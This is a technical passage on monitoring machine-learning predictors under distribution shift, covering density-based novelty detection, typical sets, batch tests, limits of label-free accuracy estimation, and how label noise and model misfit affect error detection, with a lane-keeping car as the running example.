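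The unavoidable error may also be tiny. In the wedge example, the shifted inputs all lie within the support of P, yet a detector built for this shift would misclassify only 0.5% of an equal mixture of shifted inputs and inputs from P.

When P and Q overlap, an inaccurate model of P can detect novelty better than the true density does. Suppose a model's density is proportional to p(x)/q(x), where p and q are the densities of P and Q. The model describes P incorrectly, but it ranks inputs by this ratio, which is the best possible ranking by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the result already applied to GEM.

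Li and colleagues illustrate the effect in one dimension, with familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution centred at 0. If the novel inputs follow the same curve centred at 1, scoring by the true density gives an AUROC of only 0.64, because −1 and 1 count as equally familiar. A model centred far to the left ranks larger numbers as more novel and reaches an AUROC of 0.76.

Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with images. To know the true density, they used images generated by a trained model, Glow, as the familiar data. They then trained a second Glow briefly on 40,000 of these images and used both models to detect photographs of celebrities. The second model fitted the familiar images worse but had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density, so a better density model is not always a better novelty detector.

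### The dispute over typical sets

Density scores fail badly on some pairs of image collections that people easily tell apart. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a kind of model that can both generate images and compute their density. When trained on CIFAR-10, it assigns higher densities to house numbers than to its own training images, even though it does not generate house numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the resulting AUROC is below 0.10.

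Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain this by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, about e^1536 times the density at an ordinary sample. But almost every sample lies about 55 units from the centre, because the region near the centre has too little volume to contain much probability. An input at the centre would therefore be very unusual, even though the density is highest there.

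Their remedy is to ask whether an input belongs to the typical set, which consists of inputs whose negative log-density is close to its average H, the entropy. The test raises an alarm when

|−log p(x) − H|

is too large, so that a suspiciously high density counts as evidence of novelty as much as a low one.

The stronger typical-set hypothesis is that house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, and later authors extended the idea to the data. Zhang and colleagues reject the hypothesis because they would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If the supports are disjoint, every house number has a true density of zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the supports are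 disjoint.

They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider long strings of independent digits, each 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. The string of all ones is the most probable single string, but it is not typical, because typical strings contain about 25% zeros. If we replace one typical string in the set with the all-ones string, the new set is just as small and slightly more probable. The typical set is usually preferred because it is small and contains nearly all of the probability, but this is an even better reason to prefer the new set.

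They also argue that overlap would make perfect separation impossible, but this argument is weaker. The wedge example shows that the unavoidable error can be so small that no experiment on image collections would rule it out.

Zhang and colleagues instead blame errors in the model, and they show how small these errors can be. Suppose that P spreads its probability evenly over a million images and Q over 10,000 others. A model that shifts 1% of the probability from the first group to the second gives each familiar image a probability of 0.99 in a million and each novel image 1 in a million, so it ranks every novel image as more familiar than every familiar one. But only 1% of the images it generates are novel, and the log-likelihood of a familiar image falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. The error would barely affect ordinary measures of model quality.

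Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also assume the supports are disjoint, and they explain why the fault favours simple images. In their three-dimensional illustration, a model places most of its probability in a thin, flat slab representing the familiar data, and a small share δ in a needle representing simpler novel data. The slab measures σ × σ × ε and the needle σ × ε × ε. The density is higher in the needle than in the slab whenever ε is less than σ·δ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is about ten times as high, although only about one in a thousand of the model's samples comes from the needle.

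The cause of the failures is still disputed. *Resultant* (2024) describes it as unresolved, and *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defends a typicality score by its good results on benchmarks. Those results cannot settle the dispute, because model error would also explain them. If a model wrongly gives novel images unusually high densities, a test for unusual densities will find them. Whichever explanation is right, a monitor that uses the typicality test will miss the wedge shift, just as a plain density threshold does, because the test depends on the input only through its density.

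### Densities depend on how the input is encoded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density scores for a different reason. An invertible change of encoding preserves all the information in an input, so it should not affect whether the input counts as novel. But it changes densities, which rise where the new encoding squeezes points together and fall where it spreads them apart.

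Suppose brightness u, between 0 and 1, has density 1.5 − u. A dark value of 0.1 has density 1.4 and a bright value of 0.9 has density 0.6, so the bright value looks more novel. If the camera instead stores v = √u, which is close to how many image formats compress brightness, the density of v is 2v·(1.5 − v²). The same dark value now has density 0.89 and the bright value 1.14, so the dark value looks more novel.

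Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes have almost no limits. If P has a positive density on a convex region and s(x) is any continuous function that stays above some positive number, then an invertible re-encoding of a single coordinate can make the density at each point x equal to s(x). A constant s makes the density the same everywhere, so neither density thresholds nor typicality tests can rank one input above another. In two or more dimensions, another re-encoding can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

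Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues about assuming a positive density. Zhang and colleagues argue that an input outside the support stays outside after any re-encoding, so its density remains zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Both statements are correct, but the noise does more to satisfy the theorem's assumption than to support the practical objection. To raise a density of 10^−100 to 1, a re-encoding would have to shrink local volumes by a factor of 10^100, which no ordinary image format does.

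A ratio p(x)/b(x) avoids the problem, because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor. To choose the background density b, the designer has to make an explicit guess about where novel inputs might come from. Le Lan and Dinh consider this an advantage, since a plain density score is the same ratio with an unjustified uniform background.

### What a batch of inputs can reveal

A detector can also wait for several inputs and test them together. Statisticians have long studied this problem under the name of goodness-of-fit testing, and Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit that applies to batches of any size. He considered small deviations from a known distribution in infinitely many mutually orthogonal directions. Let α be the false-alarm rate, K the largest size of deviation considered, and d_i the detection rate in direction i,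 taken where it differs most from α. Then every test satisfies

Σ (d_i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)·(exp(K²) − 1).

With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the right side is about 2.55. A test built for one known direction detects a deviation of this size 64% of the time. Each direction with a 50% detection rate accounts for 0.2025 of the 2.55, so no single test can reach that rate in more than 12 directions. Janssen measures deviations on a scale that shrinks as 1/√n for a batch of n inputs, so larger batches reveal smaller shifts. For barely detectable shifts, however, a test still has to favour a few directions over the rest.

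A larger batch can make a fixed shift much easier to detect. Nalisnick and colleagues applied their typicality test to batches and measured how often it flagged them. They used Glow and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and NotMNIST contains letters.

| Model and familiar images | Novel images | Batch of 2 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 25 |
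|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

PixelCNN gave clothing and letters almost the same distribution of densities, so a larger batch of densities contained no more evidence than a small one. A test called maximum mean discrepancy, which also had access to the images, detected 36% of the batches of two and all of the batches of ten. On handwritten digits, the typicality test did better, detecting all of the batches of ten while maximum mean discrepancy detected only 27%. One way to hedge is to use many statistics. The batch detector in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, compares likelihood values from many parts of a density model instead of a single total.

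In the wedge example, a batch of three complete inputs is nearly always enough to reveal the shift, which no number of distances can do. Under P, three independent inputs fall within some 3.6-degree wedge with probability 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%, but after the shift they always do. An alarm triggered by three inputs within any wedge of that width therefore always detects the shift and rarely gives a false alarm, and the designer does not need to know where the wedge is.

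A batch test takes time, however. These tests assume independent inputs, but successive video frames from a car show nearly the same piece of road. If an independent view takes a second, ten views take ten seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres. A hazard that appears in one frame may be gone before the batch is complete, and an alarm for the whole batch does not identify the frames on which the predictor failed.

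Bomatter and colleagues avoid the delay by treating the values within one image as a batch. They train a flow that turns familiar images into vectors of independent standard normal numbers. For a new image, they test whether the numbers in its vector are normally distributed and whether they are correlated, then combine the two results into one score. They can set the false-alarm rate using familiar images alone. But Proposition 1 still applies. Both tests give the same result if every number in the vector changes sign, so the score would miss a shift that removed the half of familiar images whose first number is negative.

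Detecting a shift also doesn't show how it affects the predictions. The three-input alarm would go off just as reliably if all inputs moved into a different wedge of the same width, where the predictor makes no mistakes.

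## Why inputs alone do not determine the error after a shift

A perfect novelty detector would always correctly identify whether an image lay inside the training support. Even with one, a monitor could not determine from a novel image alone whether the prediction was wrong.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the lane-keeping car's training data contains no snow, and its network treats the edges of a ploughed strip as lane lines. In one world, the ploughs clear exactly the lane, so the estimated offset is correct. In another, they clear a strip of the same width 50 centimetres to the left, so the estimate is wrong by 50 centimetres, which exceeds the tolerance of 20. The snowy images can be identical in both worlds, and the training images and labels are identical because the two labelling rules differ only on inputs outside the training support.

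Any monitor therefore receives the same data in both worlds and raises an alarm on the snowy images with the same probability a. Its false-alarm rate is a in the first world, where every prediction on these images is correct, and its miss rate is 1 − a in the second, where every one is wrong. The two rates add up to 1, as they would for a monitor that ignored the images and raised alarms at random. With a perfect novelty detector, an engineer can set a to 1 and prevent alarms on all other images. That may be a sensible precaution, but it treats every prediction on snow as wrong without knowing whether it is.

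### When unlabelled inputs identify accuracy

A more modest goal is to estimate how often the predictor is wrong over many new inputs, without identifying which ones it gets wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved when this is possible. Researchers call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. Garg and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the source, including its labels, and of the distribution of target inputs, so their result does not depend on how much data is available.

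Their Proposition 1 places no restriction on the classifier. Target accuracy is then identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible target labelling rule. If the rule is known, the accuracy can be calculated. To see why a single rule is necessary, suppose that two remain, that there are two classes, and that wherever the rules disagree, the classifier predicts the class that is less probable under the first rule than under the second. Its error is then higher under the first rule, although the available data are the same. It follows (Corollary 1) that without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

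Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift. Under label shift, the frequencies of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. An invented example shows how both shifts can fit the same data. A classifier reports a blocked lane whenever an image contains a dark patch. Of 1,000 source images, 100 show a blocked lane, and 90 of these contain a patch. The other 900 show a clear lane, and 90 of these also contain a patch because of shadows. The classifier is wrong on 100 images, or 10%. In a new city, half of all images contain a patch.

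| | Source | Target, if label shift | Target, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a patch | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Blocked lanes among images with a patch | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Blocked lanes among all images | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Classifier's error rate | 10% | 10% | 26% |

If the only change is that the city has more obstacles, the classifier is as accurate as before. If patches have become more common but mean the same as before, its error rate has more than doubled. A million more unlabelled images would confirm the 50% in the first row but would not show which of the two columns applies.

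In Garg and colleagues' version, each class produces normally distributed inputs. Their claim that the two explanations imply different errors for every classifier is too strong, because their derivation contains a sign error. For example, if the source classes are equally common, their centres lie two standard deviations apart, and the classifier divides them at the midpoint, its error is 15.9% under both explanations. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ. But the exception matters in practice because the accuracy of a particular classifier may be identifiable even when the labelling rule is not.

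### A camera knocked out of alignment

The labelling rule can also change while the inputs stay the same, as when a knock moves the car's camera ten centimetres to the left. If the network's errors in the offset previously followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, they exceeded the tolerance of 20 centimetres 1.2% of the time. The knock shifts the mean error to 10 centimetres, so the errors now exceed the tolerance 10.6% of the time. Moving the camera 30 centimetres would have raised this to 89%.

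The distribution of the images stays the same, so the distribution of anything computed from them does too, including novelty scores, confidence scores, the network's internal activity and the statistics of a batch of any size. Batches revealed the wedge shift because it changed the distribution of complete inputs, which does not happen here.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) contains a synthetic example of the same kind. Two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, each follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The label is X₁²·X₂ plus noise under the old rule and X₁·X₂² plus noise under the new one. In samples of 50,000, a standard statistical test found no difference between the old and new inputs or between the old and new labels. The overall distribution of labels stays the same because the new rule only swaps the roles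 of two identically distributed inputs. A model that had learned the old rule perfectly would still have a root-mean-square error of about 2.8 on the new labels, even without the noise, compared with a standard deviation of 4 for the labels themselves. Detecting this shift requires new labels matched to their inputs.

In practice, misalignment often leaves traces. The images may show more of the bonnet or a tilted horizon. A second sensor, such as satellite positioning, could expose the fault because its readings would no longer match the images in the usual way. The argument covers only shifts that leave the joint distribution of everything the monitor receives unchanged.

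A few labels can reveal errors that no number of unlabelled images can. If a mechanic measures the true offset at 16 independent places, the average discrepancy has a standard error of 2 centimetres, so a displacement of 10 centimetres is easy to detect. Labels can also show where a predictor fails. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a classifier has learned the old rule exactly, but under the new rule the labels are partly random when the input's second coordinate is below a threshold. A second model, trained on labelled target examples, can learn this threshold and mark the predictions below it as unreliable.

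### Which assumptions about the shift are enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and must produce a good classifier for the target. They considered three assumptions, two of which refer to a class H of permitted classifiers:

- Covariate shift: the labelling rule is the same for source and target.
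- Small divergence: any two classifiers in H disagree about equally often on source inputs and on target inputs. Let A be the largest difference between the two rates of disagreement.
- A good joint predictor: some classifier h* in H has low error on both distributions. Let λ be the sum of its two errors.

The second and third assumptions together are enough. For any classifier h in H,

Err_T(h) ≤ Err_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)
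≤ Err_T(h*) + P_S(h ≠ h*) + A
≤ Err_S(h) + A + λ,

where S stands for the source and T for the target. The first step holds because h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. The second replaces target disagreement by source disagreement, at a cost of at most A. The third holds because h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, if there are two classes. So a classifier with low source error also has low target error. An engineer can estimate A from unlabelled inputs if H is simple enough, but λ involves target labels.

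Covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. An example with 2,000 points, numbered in order along a line, shows what can happen without a good joint predictor. The source uses the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target uses the even-numbered ones. The classifiers are thresholds that predict 1 below some value and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so A is at most 0.001. The target labels may be all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because the source and target share no points. Whatever classifier the learner returns, its target error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

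This construction is a particular problem for novelty scores based on distance. Each target point is very close to a source point, so it would get a low novelty score even though its label is undetermined.

A different construction applies without small divergence. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which has a source error of 10% and predicts 0 for every target input. This classifier is always wrong on the target if the target labels are 1 and always right if they are 0. In both cases, some threshold has no target error and a source error of at most 20%, which narrower intervals can make as small as we like. Target labels of 0 violate the covariate shift assumption, since source inputs above 0.9 have label 1. Ben-David and colleagues fix this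 by using only odd points for the source and only even points for the target within the last interval.

The unrepaired version also shows a weakness of importance reweighting, a common method that gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. A learner that reweights would concentrate on source inputs above 0.9 and predict 1 there. Its target error would be 0 in the first case and 100% in the second, the reverse of the ordinary learner's. Reweighting can also fail at estimating error. It would estimate the 0.7 threshold's error as 100% in both cases, but the true error in the second is 0.

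These theorems concern learning, but the same constructions limit what a monitor can report about a fixed predictor. If the predictor is wrong on a share p of target inputs in one world, it is wrong on 1 − p in the other. Any single estimate of the error rate is therefore off by at least |1 − 2p|/2 in one of the two worlds. This minimum is 50 percentage points if p is 0 and zero if p is one half. When p is one half, the error rate is the same in both worlds, so it can be known exactly, but the monitor still cannot identify which predictions are wrong.

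Both proofs keep source and target inputs apart, which may look like a trick. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that learning can remain hard when they overlap heavily. The labelling rule is the same for both distributions, every input is at least half as likely under the source as under the target, and the learner has a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target. According to the theorem as Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states it, no algorithm succeeds in general if the total number of source and target examples is below

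√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. With both set to 0.1, colour images of 32 by 32 pixels would require about 10^3699 examples, though most of them could be unlabelled. This obstacle applies to learning a good predictor. For a predictor whose source error an engineer has already measured, the same overlap assumption limits the target error to twice that figure.

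### Invariant features do not remove the ambiguity

Models often do well on inputs that look very different from their training data, and the divergence bound cannot explain why. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, replace similarity of inputs with a deeper connection. The designer has a collection of candidate features, and at least one of them meets three conditions:

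- It keeps all the information needed to classify source inputs as well as possible.
- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Wherever it places a source input and a target input close together, the two have the same best label.

The designer first has to find this feature. Once it is known, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on enough source data gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible target error, even if the supports are disjoint in pixel space.

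Bhattacharjee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with points in a plane, but road signs can also illustrate it. Suppose every stop sign in the training data is a red octagon, every other sign is a blue circle, and the designer assumes that either colour or shape is the right feature. If the new signs are green octagons and green circles, unlabelled images are enough to identify shape as the right feature, because green is not close to any training colour and only shape can meet the second condition. If the new signs are red circles and blue octagons, colour and shape both meet the first two conditions but give opposite answers for every sign. If the training data had included stop signs and other signs in both colours, the source labels alone would have ruled out colour.

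Their Theorem 6 generalizes the case of the red circles. If some candidate feature meets the first two conditions but not the third, then for every learning algorithm there is another target labelling rule that agrees with the original on all source inputs and still satisfies the invariance assumption, but on which the algorithm does poorly. With a probability that does not shrink to zero, its error stays above the best achievable by a fixed amount, however much source data and unlabelled target data it receives. So even a substantial assumption about how source and target are related can leave two labelling rules that fit the available data equally well.

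Unlabelled data can test the first two conditions, but the third depends on target labels. A few labels are often enough. For example, one correctly labelled red circle shows whether colour or shape determines the label. The number of labels that suffices grows with the complexity of the collection of features. For features that consist of K of the D input coordinates, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound this complexity by K·log D, so the labels need not cover the whole input space.

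### Why accuracy estimators do well on benchmarks

Methods for estimating accuracy without target labels often work in practice, although Garg and colleagues proved that none can work in general. They also introduced one of the best of these methods, average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC computes a confidence score for each held-out source input and picks the threshold at which the share of scores below it equals the classifier's error rate on those inputs. It then estimates target error as the share of target inputs that score below that threshold.

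They compared ATC with four other methods, after adjusting the networks' confidence on source data. The last two columns of the table give the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The first covers natural shifts of ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs, and the second covers a test on everyday objects from familiar categories but with subtypes missing from the training data.

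| Method | What has to stay true on the target | ImageNet, natural shifts | Objects of new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance reweighting by confidence | Error rate at each confidence level is the same as on the source | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy | 6.0 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidences | Accuracy falls by as much as average confidence | 5.8 | 29.3 |
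| Disagreement of two networks | The networks disagree as often as one of them errs | 6.2 | 29.6 |
| ATC | The share of scores below the source threshold equals the error rate | 0.8 | 18.3 |

The small average gap of 0.8 points does not contradict the impossibility results, because many benchmark shifts preserve the labels by construction. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. On such data, the remaining question is whether a network's confidence falls with its accuracy, and ATC tracks that well. The assumption that labels are preserved is less secure for new subtypes, and every method estimated accuracy much less well on them. Garg and colleagues also describe a simple theoretical case in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly until the target inputs occupy a narrower range of the useful feature, and then overestimates it.

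If the labelling rule changed while the images stayed the same, as with the displaced camera, none of the assumptions in the table would hold, and every method would still give the old accuracy. In the example of the dark patches, a network with accurate confidence on source images would have an average confidence of 74% in the new city, which is correct under covariate shift but 16 points too low under label shift. Even a correct average does not show which predictions are wrong. ATC's estimate is correct when wrong predictions above the threshold offset right ones below it, so the total can be accurate even when many predictions fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

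*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same dependence explicit, noting that researchers have mostly studied such estimators under strong assumptions about where a change originates. Reweighting requires the labelling rule to stay the same, and optimal transport methods, which measure how far the inputs have moved, require shifts that preserve labels. The paper concerns deployments where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

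*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, meant to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for every class. The researchers used source labels to choose a separate threshold for each class, then tested the thresholds on shifted action-recognition and image data. Whether the thresholds helped or failed depended on the shift, and some classes could fail severely even when the average across classes was good.

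The proof again compares two worlds. In both, a class occurs in group A of the target inputs. It also occurs in group B, but only in the second world, and the classifier's scores for it there are poor. A rule without target labels must include the class in its prediction sets for group B to be safe in the second world, so those sets are needlessly large in the first.

Han and colleagues also calculated how many labels their procedure needs. With ten classes, a target of 90% for each and 95% confidence in the whole result, it needs at least 57 labelled target examples per class before it can set any useful threshold. Halving the permitted inaccuracy of the thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Rare classes require even more labelling. If one image in a thousand belongs to a class, finding 57 examples by random sampling means labelling about 57,000 images.

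## Errors on familiar inputs caused by label noise and model misfit

In the hypothetical example of 10,000 camera images, 190 of the 390 errors occurred on familiar images, which even a perfect novelty detector would not flag. Whether another score could detect these errors depends on their cause.

### Errors that no score can rank

For a given input x, let e(x) be the probability that the prediction f(x) is wrong. For a classifier, e(x) = 1 − p(f(x)|x). For the lane-keeping car, e(x) is the probability that the true offset is more than 20 centimetres from the estimate. If e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, the input does not determine whether an error occurs, only how likely one is.

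A monitor computes its score from x, the training data and perhaps some random numbers. Once x is fixed, the training data and random numbers contain no information about which label is drawn for a new input, so the error is independent of the score. A score can therefore separate inputs with a high error probability e(x) from inputs with a low one, but it cannot separate wrong predictions from right ones among inputs with the same e(x).

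If e(x) is the same for every input, the errors are a random sample of the inputs, so wrong and right predictions have the same distribution of scores. Every score, including confidence scores, then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting errors. If each of the 9,500 familiar images had a 2% chance of error, the expected number of errors would be 190, and no monitor could do better than raise alarms at random. If instead 380 of the images had a 50% chance of error and the rest had none, the expected number would still be 190, but a monitor that flagged those 380 images would catch every error, with about one false alarm for each.

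A pure novelty score is also limited because it ignores labels. Two prediction tasks can have the same images but different labels. In one, each image determines its label and the predictor is always right. In the other, a fair coin determines each label, so every predictor is wrong half the time. Because the training images are the same, each image gets the same novelty score in both tasks, even though the error rates differ by 50 percentage points.

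This second argument does not apply to confidence scores or to distances in feature space, because both depend on the trained network, which noisy labels change. A network trained on labels chosen by coin flip may learn to give each class a probability near 50%. Those probabilities would reveal the high error rate, but not which predictions are wrong.

### When noise varies between inputs

Errors caused by noise leave no trace in a novelty score when e(x) is constant, but they can when e(x) varies between inputs. The score will rank errors fairly well if the noise mainly affects rare inputs, and backwards if it mainly affects common ones.

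Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common regions. The predictor is wrong 40% of the time in the noisy region and 2% of the time in the clean one. Overall it is wrong on 0.20 + 0.01 = 21% of inputs. The noisy region contains 0.20/0.21 = 95.2% of the errors and 0.30/0.79 = 38.0% of the correct predictions. A score that ranks the noisy region above the clean one, with ties inside each region, has an AUROC of

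0.5 + (0.952 − 0.380)/2 = 0.786.

No score of x can do better, because within a region every input has the same chance of error.

| How the novelty score ranks the regions | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Noisy region more novel | 0.786 |
| Both equally novel | 0.5 |
| Clean region more novel | 0.214 |

The relative sizes of the two regions determine which row applies to a density score. Each region contains half of the probability, so the larger one has lower density and looks more novel. The re-encodings of Le Lan and Dinh can stretch one region and shrink the other, which would move the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.214 without changing any predictions.

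For the car, the correlation between novelty and error could go either way. Night images may be both rare and hard to read, in which case novelty would help predict error. But heavy traffic wears away paint, so the most familiar roads may have the faintest lines.

Even the best score is of limited use here. A monitor that flags the whole noisy region catches 95% of the errors, but it flags half of all inputs, and 60% of those flags are false alarms.

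### Splitting the error into noise and misfit

Take a classifier h with two classes, and let η(x) be the probability that the true label is 1. The best possible prediction is the more probable class, which is right with probability max(η, 1 − η). Write η_h(x) for the probability that h is right, which is η where h predicts 1 and 1 − η where it predicts 0. Then

e(x) = [1 − max(η, 1 − η)] + [max(η, 1 − η) − η_h].

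The first bracket is the Bayes error at x, which no predictor using only x can avoid. The second is misfit, the added error from predicting the less probable class. If η is 0.9, a prediction of 1 is wrong 10% of the time, all from noise. A prediction of 0 is wrong 90% of the time, with 10 percentage points from noise and 80 from misfit.

In regression, the expected squared error splits in a similar way:

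E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y|x) + (f(x) − E[y|x])².

Suppose that, for a given image, the true offset varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, and the network's estimate is 12 centimetres to the left of that mean. The expected squared error is 36 + 144 = 180, but this alone does not determine how often the estimate misses the 20-centimetre tolerance. If the variation is normal, the estimate misses 9.1% of the time. Removing the bias and keeping the same noise would reduce this to 0.09%. An unbiased estimate with enough normal noise to give the same expected squared error of 180 would miss 13.6% of the time.

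Noise and misfit limit a monitor in different ways. If the input determines the label, e(x) is always 0 or 1, so some score of x identifies every error. A novelty score may not, as in the wedge example. If the labels are noisy, even complete knowledge of the labelling rule would not reveal which individual predictions are wrong.

### Where the errors come from

The formula for e(x) puts several kinds of noise into one term, although they call for different remedies.

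| Cause | Example | What would reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | The label is whether the driver ahead will brake, and the driver has not yet decided | Predicting later, when more has happened |
| Wrong ground truth | The survey that recorded the car's true offset was 30 centimetres out | Better or repeated measurements |
| Aliasing: one image fits several states | Worn paint makes two positions look the same | Another sensor or a sharper camera |
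| Systematic misfit | The lane curve is too simple for tight bends, so the estimate is wrong on all of them | A more suitable model or more training data |

Label errors also distort the evaluation of monitors. Suppose a two-class predictor is wrong on 2% of inputs, and the recorded labels are wrong on 5%, independently of the predictor's errors. Then 6.8% of the predictions disagree with the recorded labels, but 72% of these apparent errors are correct predictions. A monitor that flags all the real errors and only those has an AUROC of 1 against the true labels but only 0.64 against the recorded ones.

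Aliasing is different because the car has one true offset, but the image does not determine it. Suppose a worn road produces the same grey image whether the car is 25 centimetres left or right of the lane centre, and both positions are equally likely. No estimate is within 20 centimetres of both positions, so every predictor errs at least half the time on these images.

If a second sensor identifies the correct side 90% of the time, a predictor that follows it errs on 10% of the grey images. If 4% of all images are grey, they contribute 2 percentage points to the overall Bayes error with the camera alone and 0.4 with both sensors. The Bayes error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. An extra input can lower it but never raise it, since a predictor can always ignore the extra input.

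The second sensor can help a monitor even if the predictor uses only the camera. Suppose the predictor always guesses "left" on grey images, and the monitor raises an alarm when the second sensor reads "right". The monitor catches 90% of the errors on these images and flags 10% of the correct predictions, for an AUROC of 0.9. With the image alone, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5. But a density-based novelty score that received both sensor readings would still have an AUROC of 0.5, because grey images occur equally often with "left" and "right" readings.

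### Checking a published bound

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses a similar split to explain how much a classifier gains by declining to answer. A selective classifier answers only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Its coverage c is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs.

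They compare the classifier's selective accuracy with that of an oracle that answers all the inputs the classifier gets right before any it gets wrong. If the classifier gets a fraction a of all inputs right, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. The gap Δ(c) is the oracle's accuracy minus the selective accuracy.

With noisy labels, no score computed from x alone can match this oracle. A simulation in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) matches the oracle's accuracy exactly, but it assigns each score according to whether the prediction was right. In the two-region example, the classifier is right 79% of the time, so the oracle's accuracy at a coverage of 0.79 is 1, while the best score computed from x achieves only 0.84.

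The main theorem of Rabanser and Papernot bounds the gap by a sum of three terms. Let A be the region of inputs that the selective classifier answers, and let A* be a region of the same probability where η_h is highest. In the two-class case, the terms are:

- Bayes term: the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over A.
- Approximation term: the average of |η_h − η| over A.
- Ranking term: the average of η_h over A* minus its average over A.

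The theorem is false as printed. The approximation term should measure misfit, but η_h equals η wherever the classifier predicts 1, so the term is zero there however bad the prediction is. Suppose η is 0.1 for every input and the classifier always predicts 1. All inputs are equally likely to produce an error, so the ranking term is 0. The Bayes term is 0.1 and the approximation term is 0, so the bound is 0.1. But at any coverage up to 0.1, the oracle's accuracy is 1 and the selective accuracy is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The gap exceeds the bound at every coverage below 0.5.

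The approximation term can also be too large. If the classifier always predicts 0, which is the best choice here, there is no misfit, but the term is still 0.8.

The detailed proof contains two mistakes. The first is to infer that if η_h averages a, it equals 1 on at least a fraction a of the inputs. In the counterexample, η_h averages 0.1 but never equals 1. The second is to derive the Bayes and approximation terms from the average difference between η_h and an indicator of whether the prediction is right. That average is always zero, because η_h is the probability that the prediction is right. Rabanser repeats the theorem and proof without correcting them.

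The theorem is easy to repair. Replace the approximation term with the misfit max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, and average both this and the Bayes error over A* instead of A. Because the oracle's accuracy is at most 1,

Δ(c) ≤ 1 − (average of η_h over A)
= (Bayes error over A*) + (misfit over A*) + (ranking term),

and the first line is an equality for coverage up to a. In the counterexample the sum is now 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9, as it should be. Averaging the corrected terms over A would also give a valid bound, but it would count the cost of poor ranking twice.

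The repaired version shows how different scores perform in the two-region example at 50% coverage, assuming the classifier always predicts the more probable class and so has no misfit.

| Inputs answered | Selective accuracy | Gap | Bayes error over A* | Ranking term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean region | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A random half | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
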